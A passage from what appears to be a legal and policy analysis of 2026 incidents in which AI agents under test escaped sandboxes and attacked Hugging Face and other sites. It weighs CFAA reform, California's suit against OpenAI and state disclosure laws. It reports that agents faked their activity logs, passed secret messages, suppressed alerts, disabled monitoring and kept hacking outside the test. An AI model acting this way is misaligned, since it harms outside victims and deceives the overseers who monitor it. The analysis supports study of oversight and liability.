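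The words "should have known" would greatly widen liability, because they could cover a developer that was merely careless. Hawley told the hearing that he was concerned about products made "in a reckless kind of way", and a reckless developer is aware of the risk. The part of the CFAA that lets victims sue, by contrast, now expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. Every leading developer knows that its best agents can hack, because it tests them for that ability. Under the reported wording, nearly every case would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a jury would decide that after those safeguards had failed to prevent a break-in.

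LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. For serious physical injuries or deaths, where compensation matters most, he recommended strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. He did not propose imprisoning people who had done nothing wrong.

Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Congress could meet that concern by making it an offence to recklessly operate software that enters other people's computers, without using the term "AI". The offence would cover an agent, a worm like Morris's and future kinds of software. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a person was aware of the risk.

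The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* argues against any new statute. It contends that the basic rules of property and contract that judges developed over centuries can cover AI agents, whereas laws written for a new technology tend to protect established companies and soon become outdated. The essay wrongly predicted that Amazon would win its appeal, but its main argument is still a good one for disputes between companies over shopping bots. Judge-made rules can't fill a gap in criminal law, however, because federal courts can't create crimes, so only Congress can make reckless operation of an agent a federal offence.

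### Agents that obey the law themselves

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, argues that because today's models can read and reason about statutes, the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey them. An agent would owe duties without having rights, so it would not become a legal person. It would refuse a user's illegal orders. The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their user and they expect to get away with it.

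Nobody can usefully fine or imprison an agent, so the duty would have to bind people. The article gives lawsuits and fines a role after the event. In high-stakes settings, above all government, it would also require anyone deploying an agent to show beforehand that the agent follows the law. Such prior approval goes well beyond an amendment to hacking law. The proposal is more modest about which laws agents should follow. It covers the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and agents could sometimes take an action whose legality is in doubt.

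Some agents refused to take part in the summer's break-ins or stopped, which suggests that this could work some of the time. A stronger disposition to obey the law might have stopped Opus 4.7, which understood the situation and continued. It might not have stopped Claude Mythos 5, which talked itself out of the correct belief that it was on the real internet and so could still break the law while wanting to obey it.

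To measure how well a model can hack, developers often remove the safeguards that would make it refuse. Most of the known break-ins happened during tests of this kind. A requirement to obey the law would need an exception for such tests, or at least a way for an agent to tell permitted targets from real ones.

### Punishing accidents, and what it might discourage

The obvious objection to a broader offence is that it could criminalise honest mistakes. Anthropic's break-ins began with a misunderstanding about whether an outside firm's test machines were online. Under a "should have known" standard, the engineer who failed to check might be prosecuted. Prison is a harsh punishment for a mistake, and threatening it does little to make people notice what they have overlooked.

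American law sometimes punishes managers for failing to prevent harm they did not intend. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse. He had the authority to fix the problem and had not done so. The offence was a misdemeanour and his fine was $250. A similar offence for executives who have the power to halt a dangerous test would suit the facts at OpenAI, where knowledge and authority belonged to different people. It would give leaders a reason to make sure that alarming news reached them, without convicting anyone of hacking. But a penalty large enough to deter a rich company would raise the objection about accidents again.

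Fear of prosecution could also lead developers to test less. A company that never measured whether its model could hack would have fewer incidents in the laboratory and perhaps worse ones after release. The Justice Department has dealt with a similar worry about security researchers who probe other people's systems in good faith, and Bailey helped develop the policies that moved it away from prosecuting them. Congress could protect AI testing in a comparable way, provided the developer had checked that its machines were isolated and was monitoring the agents live. OpenAI would have struggled to meet that condition in July, and Anthropic would have failed it.

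Some protection of this kind may come from companies' records. Cohen and colleagues advise clients to record each decision to relax a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. Such records could improve decisions by requiring someone to approve them by name. They could also become a formality that shields the company whatever happens in the test.

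A broader offence might also discourage disclosure. If a company's voluntary search of old test records, like Anthropic's in July, could produce evidence for a felony charge against its own staff, its lawyers might well advise against searching. Prosecutors and regulators would then lose their main source of information.

A duty to report would reduce this problem. According to 葉, Ohm told the senators that no such duty now exists for attacks on frontier models or their misuse by hostile forces. In aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential federal scheme can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not extend to crimes or accidents. A law on AI agents could likewise treat a company that reports a break-in within days more leniently than one that conceals it.

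### What an amendment could fix

Congress could amend the law to specify whose access it is when an agent acts, so that the answer no longer depends on which computer relays the traffic. It could also make it an offence to recklessly operate an agent that breaks into someone's computer, even if the agent damages nothing. Prosecutors could then put the alert of 27 June and the resumption of tests on 7 July before a jury, though they might still lose. Their case would be weaker over the Medicare portal, where an agent with an ordinary research task did something its operators had less reason to expect.

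Other weaknesses would remain however the law was redrafted. The maximum fine for a company convicted of a federal felony is generally $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offence, whichever is greater. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, OpenAI would have faced at most $10 million for that offence, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Congress could raise the maximum, but a larger fine would deter only people who see the danger. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June apparently did not think they were risking an attack on another company.

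Prosecutors also get involved late. The threat of a charge might have persuaded someone at OpenAI to stop the test in June, but no prosecutor knew the test was running, and the CFAA would not have given prosecutors the power to halt it.

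## California's civil suit against OpenAI

Prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the July break-in, but many civil claims do not require intent. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad areas of state law, public nuisance and unfair competition.

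### What the state alleges

Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, yet removed their safeguards for testing, put them in an environment with exploitable flaws and missed or ignored signs that agents had got out. Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, which supports his case. So does OpenAI's own account, cited in the complaint, that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta says this revealed "alarming gaps" in the company's security and monitoring.

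The state also relies on OpenAI's statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the earlier cases involved the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

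Bonta calls these "80 known incidents". OpenAI supplied the figure, so it can hardly dispute it, but it is hard to tell from the figure alone how serious the incidents were or how many tests the company ran. Bonta blames OpenAI for the missing detail, saying it answered his subpoena of 30 September with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Finally, the state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public. OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks.

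### Public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a remedy for problems such as blocked highways and polluted rivers. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, for example by harming health or obstructing the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must prove that OpenAI created or helped to create such a condition, and that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. A court decides whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

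The state does not have to show that anyone wanted to cause harm, although knowledge of the danger can matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was hazardous. That may be one reason Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

Lawyers disagree about how broadly public nuisance law should apply. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, considers it poorly suited to harm caused by products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it. Bonta has a good answer to that objection because he is suing over tests that OpenAI ran on its own machines. His case is closer to one against a factory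 that let a chemical escape than to one against a company that sold paint decades ago.

Bonta may find it harder to prove that the nuisance affects enough people. Most of the known victims are organisations, and several are outside California, though the Wikimedia Foundation is based in San Francisco. Bonta argues that a future loss of control could endanger almost any product or service that uses a computer or the internet. This argument covers the whole community, but it is very broad. Many companies expose internet users to some risk by selling faulty software, and a judge will want a limit that does not make them all public nuisances.

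OpenAI can also argue that hacking tests have social value because they let developers find out what a model can do before releasing it to the public. That justifies running the tests, but it is a much weaker justification for running them on machines from which agents could reach the internet.

### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the attorney general must show that it was likely to mislead the public, but not that it was intended to deceive or that any particular customer relied on it. A judge decides the claim without a jury.

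This is probably the safer of the two claims, because the judge can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did. The law also covers statements made outside advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a suit over public statements Nike had made in press releases and letters about working conditions in its suppliers' factories.

OpenAI's best defence may be that it did not hide the danger. According to the state, the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and Bonta uses those warnings to show that the attack was foreseeable. However, a general warning would not correct a specific assurance that staff were watching every test. Much depends on the exact wording of the assurance, since courts treat a general claim to take safety seriously as too vague to deceive anyone.

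Like an FTC deception case, this claim can make a voluntary promise enforceable, but only against a company that made one. A developer that never published a monitoring policy can't mislead anyone by ignoring it, so lawyers may advise their clients to promise less. California's disclosure statute limits how far large developers can do this by requiring them to publish safety frameworks.

### Penalties and profits

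The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would barely notice. If each misleading message to a Californian counted, a million messages would produce a theoretical maximum of $5 billion. Courts have counted messages before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 communications. Judges also consider how wilful the conduct was and how much the defendant can pay, so they rarely treat the maximum as a starting point.

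Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, a remedy known as disgorgement. In principle, this deters better than a fixed penalty because it removes the gain from careless practices. But the main model in the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so the state would have to show how much careless testing contributed to profits from other products. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost.

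### A court order as safety regulation

Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices (an injunction) and remove the nuisance (abatement). A judge could require the company to isolate its test machines, monitor every hacking test, stop a run after a serious alert and promptly notify anyone whose systems its agents enter. Such an order would closely resemble safety regulation, but for one company. OpenAI says it has already adopted some of these measures, and an order would prevent it from dropping them when they became expensive. It would also cover unreleased models, which the federal review covers late or not at all.

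Writing the order would require a good deal of technical knowledge. The judge would have to find out how the agents escaped, whether the repairs would hold against a stronger model, and how often monitoring software misses an attack or raises a false alarm. The judge would also have to define "monitoring". Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that evaluators, including METR, testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An order that merely required monitoring software would therefore leave a serious weakness.

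An injunction must also be clear enough for the defendant to know what it forbids. An order to use "adequate safeguards" would probably be too vague, while one that specified today's software could be out of date within months. A judge could instead require a result, such as keeping test agents off outside networks unless a named person approves access. The court could also appoint an expert to inspect the company and report back, and could revise the order as models changed.

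A judge has supervised a dangerous California company before. The utility PG&E was convicted of felonies after a deadly gas explosion, and the federal judge William Alsup oversaw its probation for five years. He had the help of a monitor and set conditions on how PG&E maintained its power lines. During that time its equipment started wildfires that killed more than 100 people, and in 2022 Alsup concluded that PG&E remained "a continuing menace to California". The fires might have been worse without him, but the case is a reason not to expect too much from a judge, even one who learns the subject and has a monitor inside the company.

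The penalties for violating an injunction are also modest. An intentional violation of an unfair competition injunction carries a penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a single violation lasting all year would cost at most about $2.2 million. The judge could do more by ordering a dangerous test to stop.

Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. The agreement did not prevent the break-ins, so a new order that again relied mostly on an internal committee would be hard to defend.

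### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

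The complaint about being singled out is a weak defence to liability. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed break-ins of their own, but a driver can't usually escape a speeding fine because other people were speeding. A common practice can also be unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs had none. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new precautions.

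OpenAI's complaint does have force as an argument about the remedy. An order against one developer would leave its competitors free to spend less time and money on testing. Bonta could sue them too, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that his office was monitoring the rest of the industry. But separate suits could produce different rules for each company, so OpenAI's call for industry-wide standards is in effect an argument for legislation.

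The company's repairs might also persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, because courts generally issue one only if the harm is likely to recur. Bonta can reply that the worst practices stopped only after victims had suffered, and that OpenAI could resume them. Headwaters Wire reports that he also cites the company's pause in training its most capable models, which lasted six days from 25 September.

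### Private claims for negligence

A victim could sue for negligence instead, which means failing to take reasonable care. Hugging Face, for example, would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused a loss the law compensates. Proving a breach is difficult in a field with few settled standards. Jurors might look at OpenAI's own policies and at what its competitors do, but those competitors also let models reach the internet. California courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, so a victim might not recover the cost of investigating a break-in unless property was also damaged.

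Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, nevertheless gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for liability over foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Much of the earlier scholarship favoured other doctrines, but Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is flexible enough for systems with so many uses and takes better account of the benefits that risky work brings to other people. Because the standard is so flexible, however, developers may wait years for enough verdicts to learn what reasonable care requires.

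Other private claims also have problems. A plaintiff who alleges a design defect normally has to identify the defect, but The National Law Review points out that often nobody understands precisely why a generative model made a particular choice. Bonta avoids much of this difficulty because he does not need to explain why an agent attacked Hugging Face if he can show that OpenAI left a route to the internet open and failed to watch it.

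In late September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The group must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission", as the hacking law requires, and that the group is entitled to sue over an attack on someone else's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

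Other states are combining several legal theories. Florida pleaded negligence, strict liability and public nuisance in its June 2026 civil suit (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states coordinated their suits and share lawyers but filed separately, so different judges could order different changes to the same product.

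### Where the case stands

By early December the California court had apparently made no significant ruling, and OpenAI had not publicly filed a response. Defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Bonta wrote in his newsletter of 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

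OpenAI may first ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the alleged conduct, even if it happened, broke neither law. A refusal would establish only that the claims deserve a hearing. A final judgment could take much longer. The lead-paint litigation began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge can order temporary measures much sooner, but normally only if the state asks for them and is likely to win.

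If Bonta won only on unfair competition, developers would learn that they must describe their testing truthfully, but they could still run dangerous tests. A win on public nuisance, followed by a detailed injunction, would give defenders of existing law their best example yet, because a court would have restrained the development of unreleased models without a new AI statute. But the court would have acted only after months of break-ins, and against a single company.

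If California lost, the implications would depend on the judge's reason. If the judge found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care or had already fixed the problem, public nuisance law would still be available against a more careless developer. If the judge held that public nuisance law does not cover AI testing, the case for a statute would be considerably stronger. A settlement would leave open whether the law covers AI testing, but it could change OpenAI's practices years before a final judgment.

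## State laws that make disclosure compulsory

Bonta sued OpenAI under laws much older than AI, but California also has a statute written for the most capable models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. All three require disclosure but let developers set most of the safety standard themselves.

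The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor. According to Singer and colleagues in *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts developers to design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and then gives officials ways to check their claims. The disclosures should also give legislators better evidence for later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

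### What the three laws require

The disclosure requirements apply above thresholds of computing power and revenue. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that only a few companies may meet both thresholds now, but that the number could rise rapidly by 2030.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
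| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each yearly audit |
| Incidents they must report | Injury after theft of or tampering with a model; catastrophic harm; injury from loss of control; some deception of the developer | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours |
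| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

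New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's and signed the final amendment in March 2026. But New York kept the shorter deadline, and Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the state's new office can write rules. The office could therefore tighten some requirements without waiting for the legislature.

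These laws also apply to models that a developer uses only in-house. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under that wording, a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The state keeps the summaries confidential, and SB 53 gives officials no power to halt a model that worries them.

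### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". While the bill was before the legislature, a press release from its author, Scott Wiener, on the California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples. The July break-in seems to fit both. But the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is narrower and covers four kinds of event:

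1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results. Agents took over machines inside OpenAI, but no one is known to have been hurt.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The July agents did carry out a cyberattack and evade control, but the known losses were nowhere near $1 billion.
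3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control, but again without any known injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Nobody has to be hurt. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

The only serious argument that OpenAI had to report rests on its agents' deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exception as exempting the kind of test OpenAI was running. That interpretation seems too broad, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and OpenAI had not set out to test whether agents would deceive their developer. But the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to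 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

It is harder to say whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacked another company without their developer noticing, which suggests that a stronger model could do far more damage. OpenAI could reply that these agents mostly copied files in search of a test's scoring rules.

California's officials in effect agreed with OpenAI's reading. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". His office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable as a general policy, but an attack by a developer's own escaped agents is close to the danger the legislature named in the law's opening findings. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

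The deadline might have mattered as much as the definition. If the agents' secret message board had been reportable when staff identified it on 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. Officials could have asked OpenAI why the test was still running, although they could not have ordered the company to stop it.

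OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This may be a clearer case. If agents did this by deception during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported it. The state is due to begin publishing anonymised yearly totals in January 2027.

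Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July break-in. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

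### Companies that write their own rules

A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages internal use. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer only has to explain whether and how it deals with the risks. But once it has published its framework, breaking its own rules violates state law.

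Compulsory disclosure solves a problem with the federal accord, which sets no penalty for companies that ignore their promises. Brookings, a research institute, observes that much of SB 53 writes into law what the major companies already claim to do, which holds competitors to the same rules. A developer that pays for careful testing then has less reason to fear that a rival will quietly skip its own.

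The same mechanism rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for loss of control and publish a score before release, while another promises to consider testing where appropriate. If both release a model without testing it, only the first has clearly broken the law, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second promise.

In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assess each new model for four risks (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three tiers for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges at least three violations.

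OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and says the new document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that had just become real. On the published facts, the Midas Project has a good case, although OpenAI might argue that it promised to assign tiers, not to publish them. SB 53 weakens that argument because it separately requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework. If the framework had not mentioned tiers, the Midas Project would have had much less to allege.

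Some parts of the laws, however, discourage developers from weakening their promises or keeping them vague. A California developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so journalists and competitors can see what it has dropped. New York requires detail, which should make it harder for developers to rely on generalities. But public attention has not stopped companies from weakening their promises. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Competition may explain this better than SB 53 does, but a law that enforces only existing promises can't stop companies from weakening or dropping them.

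### Small penalties and little enforcement

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $350 billion in 2024, or about $1 million every 90 seconds. Three violations by OpenAI would cost it at most $3 million if each counted once. A court could count more violations, but the statute also ties the amount to each one's severity. For the largest developers, the publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

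Under SB 53, developers with less than $500 million in revenue also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the law's penalty clause names only large developers. A well-funded start-up that trained a very capable model before earning much money could fail to report an incident without facing that penalty.

California's attorney general may have a stronger remedy in the Unfair Competition Law, because courts read its ban on "unlawful" practices to cover violations of other statutes. SB 53 provides that its duties add to those under existing law. A court might therefore issue an order against a developer that breaches its own framework, which would matter far more to a rich company than a $1 million penalty.

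By early December the attorney general had apparently not sought a penalty under SB 53. Seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator responsible for overseeing it as chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark doesn't mean that companies are breaking the law.

### When publication changes behaviour

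Evidence from other industries suggests that disclosure works best when the information is easy to compare and someone will act on it. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since the late 1980s. Investors could compare the figures, and managers cared how investors reacted. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most after the figures became public later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

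The evidence from restaurants is more doubtful. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the result with better data. It found that the fall in illness largely reflected a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California before the grades began, and that neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading saw the same fall. Published scores can therefore improve without much change in the underlying danger.

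AI frameworks are harder to use than either. Each developer picks its own risk categories and thresholds, so a bank choosing between two models can't directly compare their scores. Customers also have little reason to avoid a developer whose tests endanger other people. Publication seems more likely to work through people with the time and skill to read the documents closely, such as insurers, large customers, prosecutors and groups like the Midas Project. They could do more if states required common measures, such as the number of serious monitoring alerts and how long staff took to respond.

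### Who checks the disclosures

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the first in the country to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit tests compliance with the framework requirements, so it should catch a developer that ignores its own rules, but it may not expose weak rules because a developer can fully comply with vague commitments.

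California chose to regulate the auditors first. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, under which the Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to evaluate AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors and sets expectations that they be objective and independent of the companies they assess. SB 53 still only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, a year after the deadline for the accord's signatories to hire auditors.

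Who pays an auditor may matter as much as the auditor's qualifications. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and faced spot checks. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. A state could copy this by assigning auditors to AI developers and charging the developers a fee, though it would need enough auditors who understand frontier models and do not depend on the companies for other work.

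### The patchwork objection and federal preemption

Many opponents of these laws object less to disclosure than to states requiring it. If every state wrote its own definitions and deadlines, a developer would have to follow 50 sets of rules for one product. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londono argues that experience with other digital technologies shows such a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". He wants a single federal law that overrides the states. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer object on democratic grounds that a few large states would be imposing their will on the rest of the country. Texans who disagree with California's rules, for example, can't vote out the legislators who wrote them.

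On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. In March 2026 the White House therefore asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, after two earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws had failed there (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026).

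In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) credits the order with helping to narrow or roll back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop those in California, New York and Illinois. In August, KPMG still thought it was unclear whether the administration would challenge the laws in those last three states.

The outcome of a court challenge to these laws would be uncertain. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills risk violating the Constitution because their costs to the rest of the country far outweigh their local benefits. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farmers affected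 were in other states. A free speech challenge may be stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and other disputed content. Safety frameworks are more technical, but a developer could argue that having to publish one also forces it to express opinions.

The states' best reply to the charge that they have created a patchwork is that their laws are largely consistent. The laws share thresholds and most definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three standard deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have together created a de facto national standard. The heaviest duties also do not apply to most start-ups, the companies that the December order was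 supposed to protect. Support for such laws is not confined to one party, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan.

This reply is strong for now but could weaken. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. New York's office may write rules that no other state adopts, and Illinois already requires audits that the other states don't. California's legislators evidently accept the case for uniformity within the state, because SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject.

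Under SB 53, California can also let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. A federal guidance document can qualify, and a developer that chose to follow it and then failed to would be breaking California law. The federal government could therefore write a standard with no penalty of its own, and California could enforce it.

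## The European Union's binding duties for general-purpose models

Most developers that California's law covers also offer their models in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer that does not comply, require changes to a model or have it taken off the market. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office.

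### Which models pose "systemic risk"

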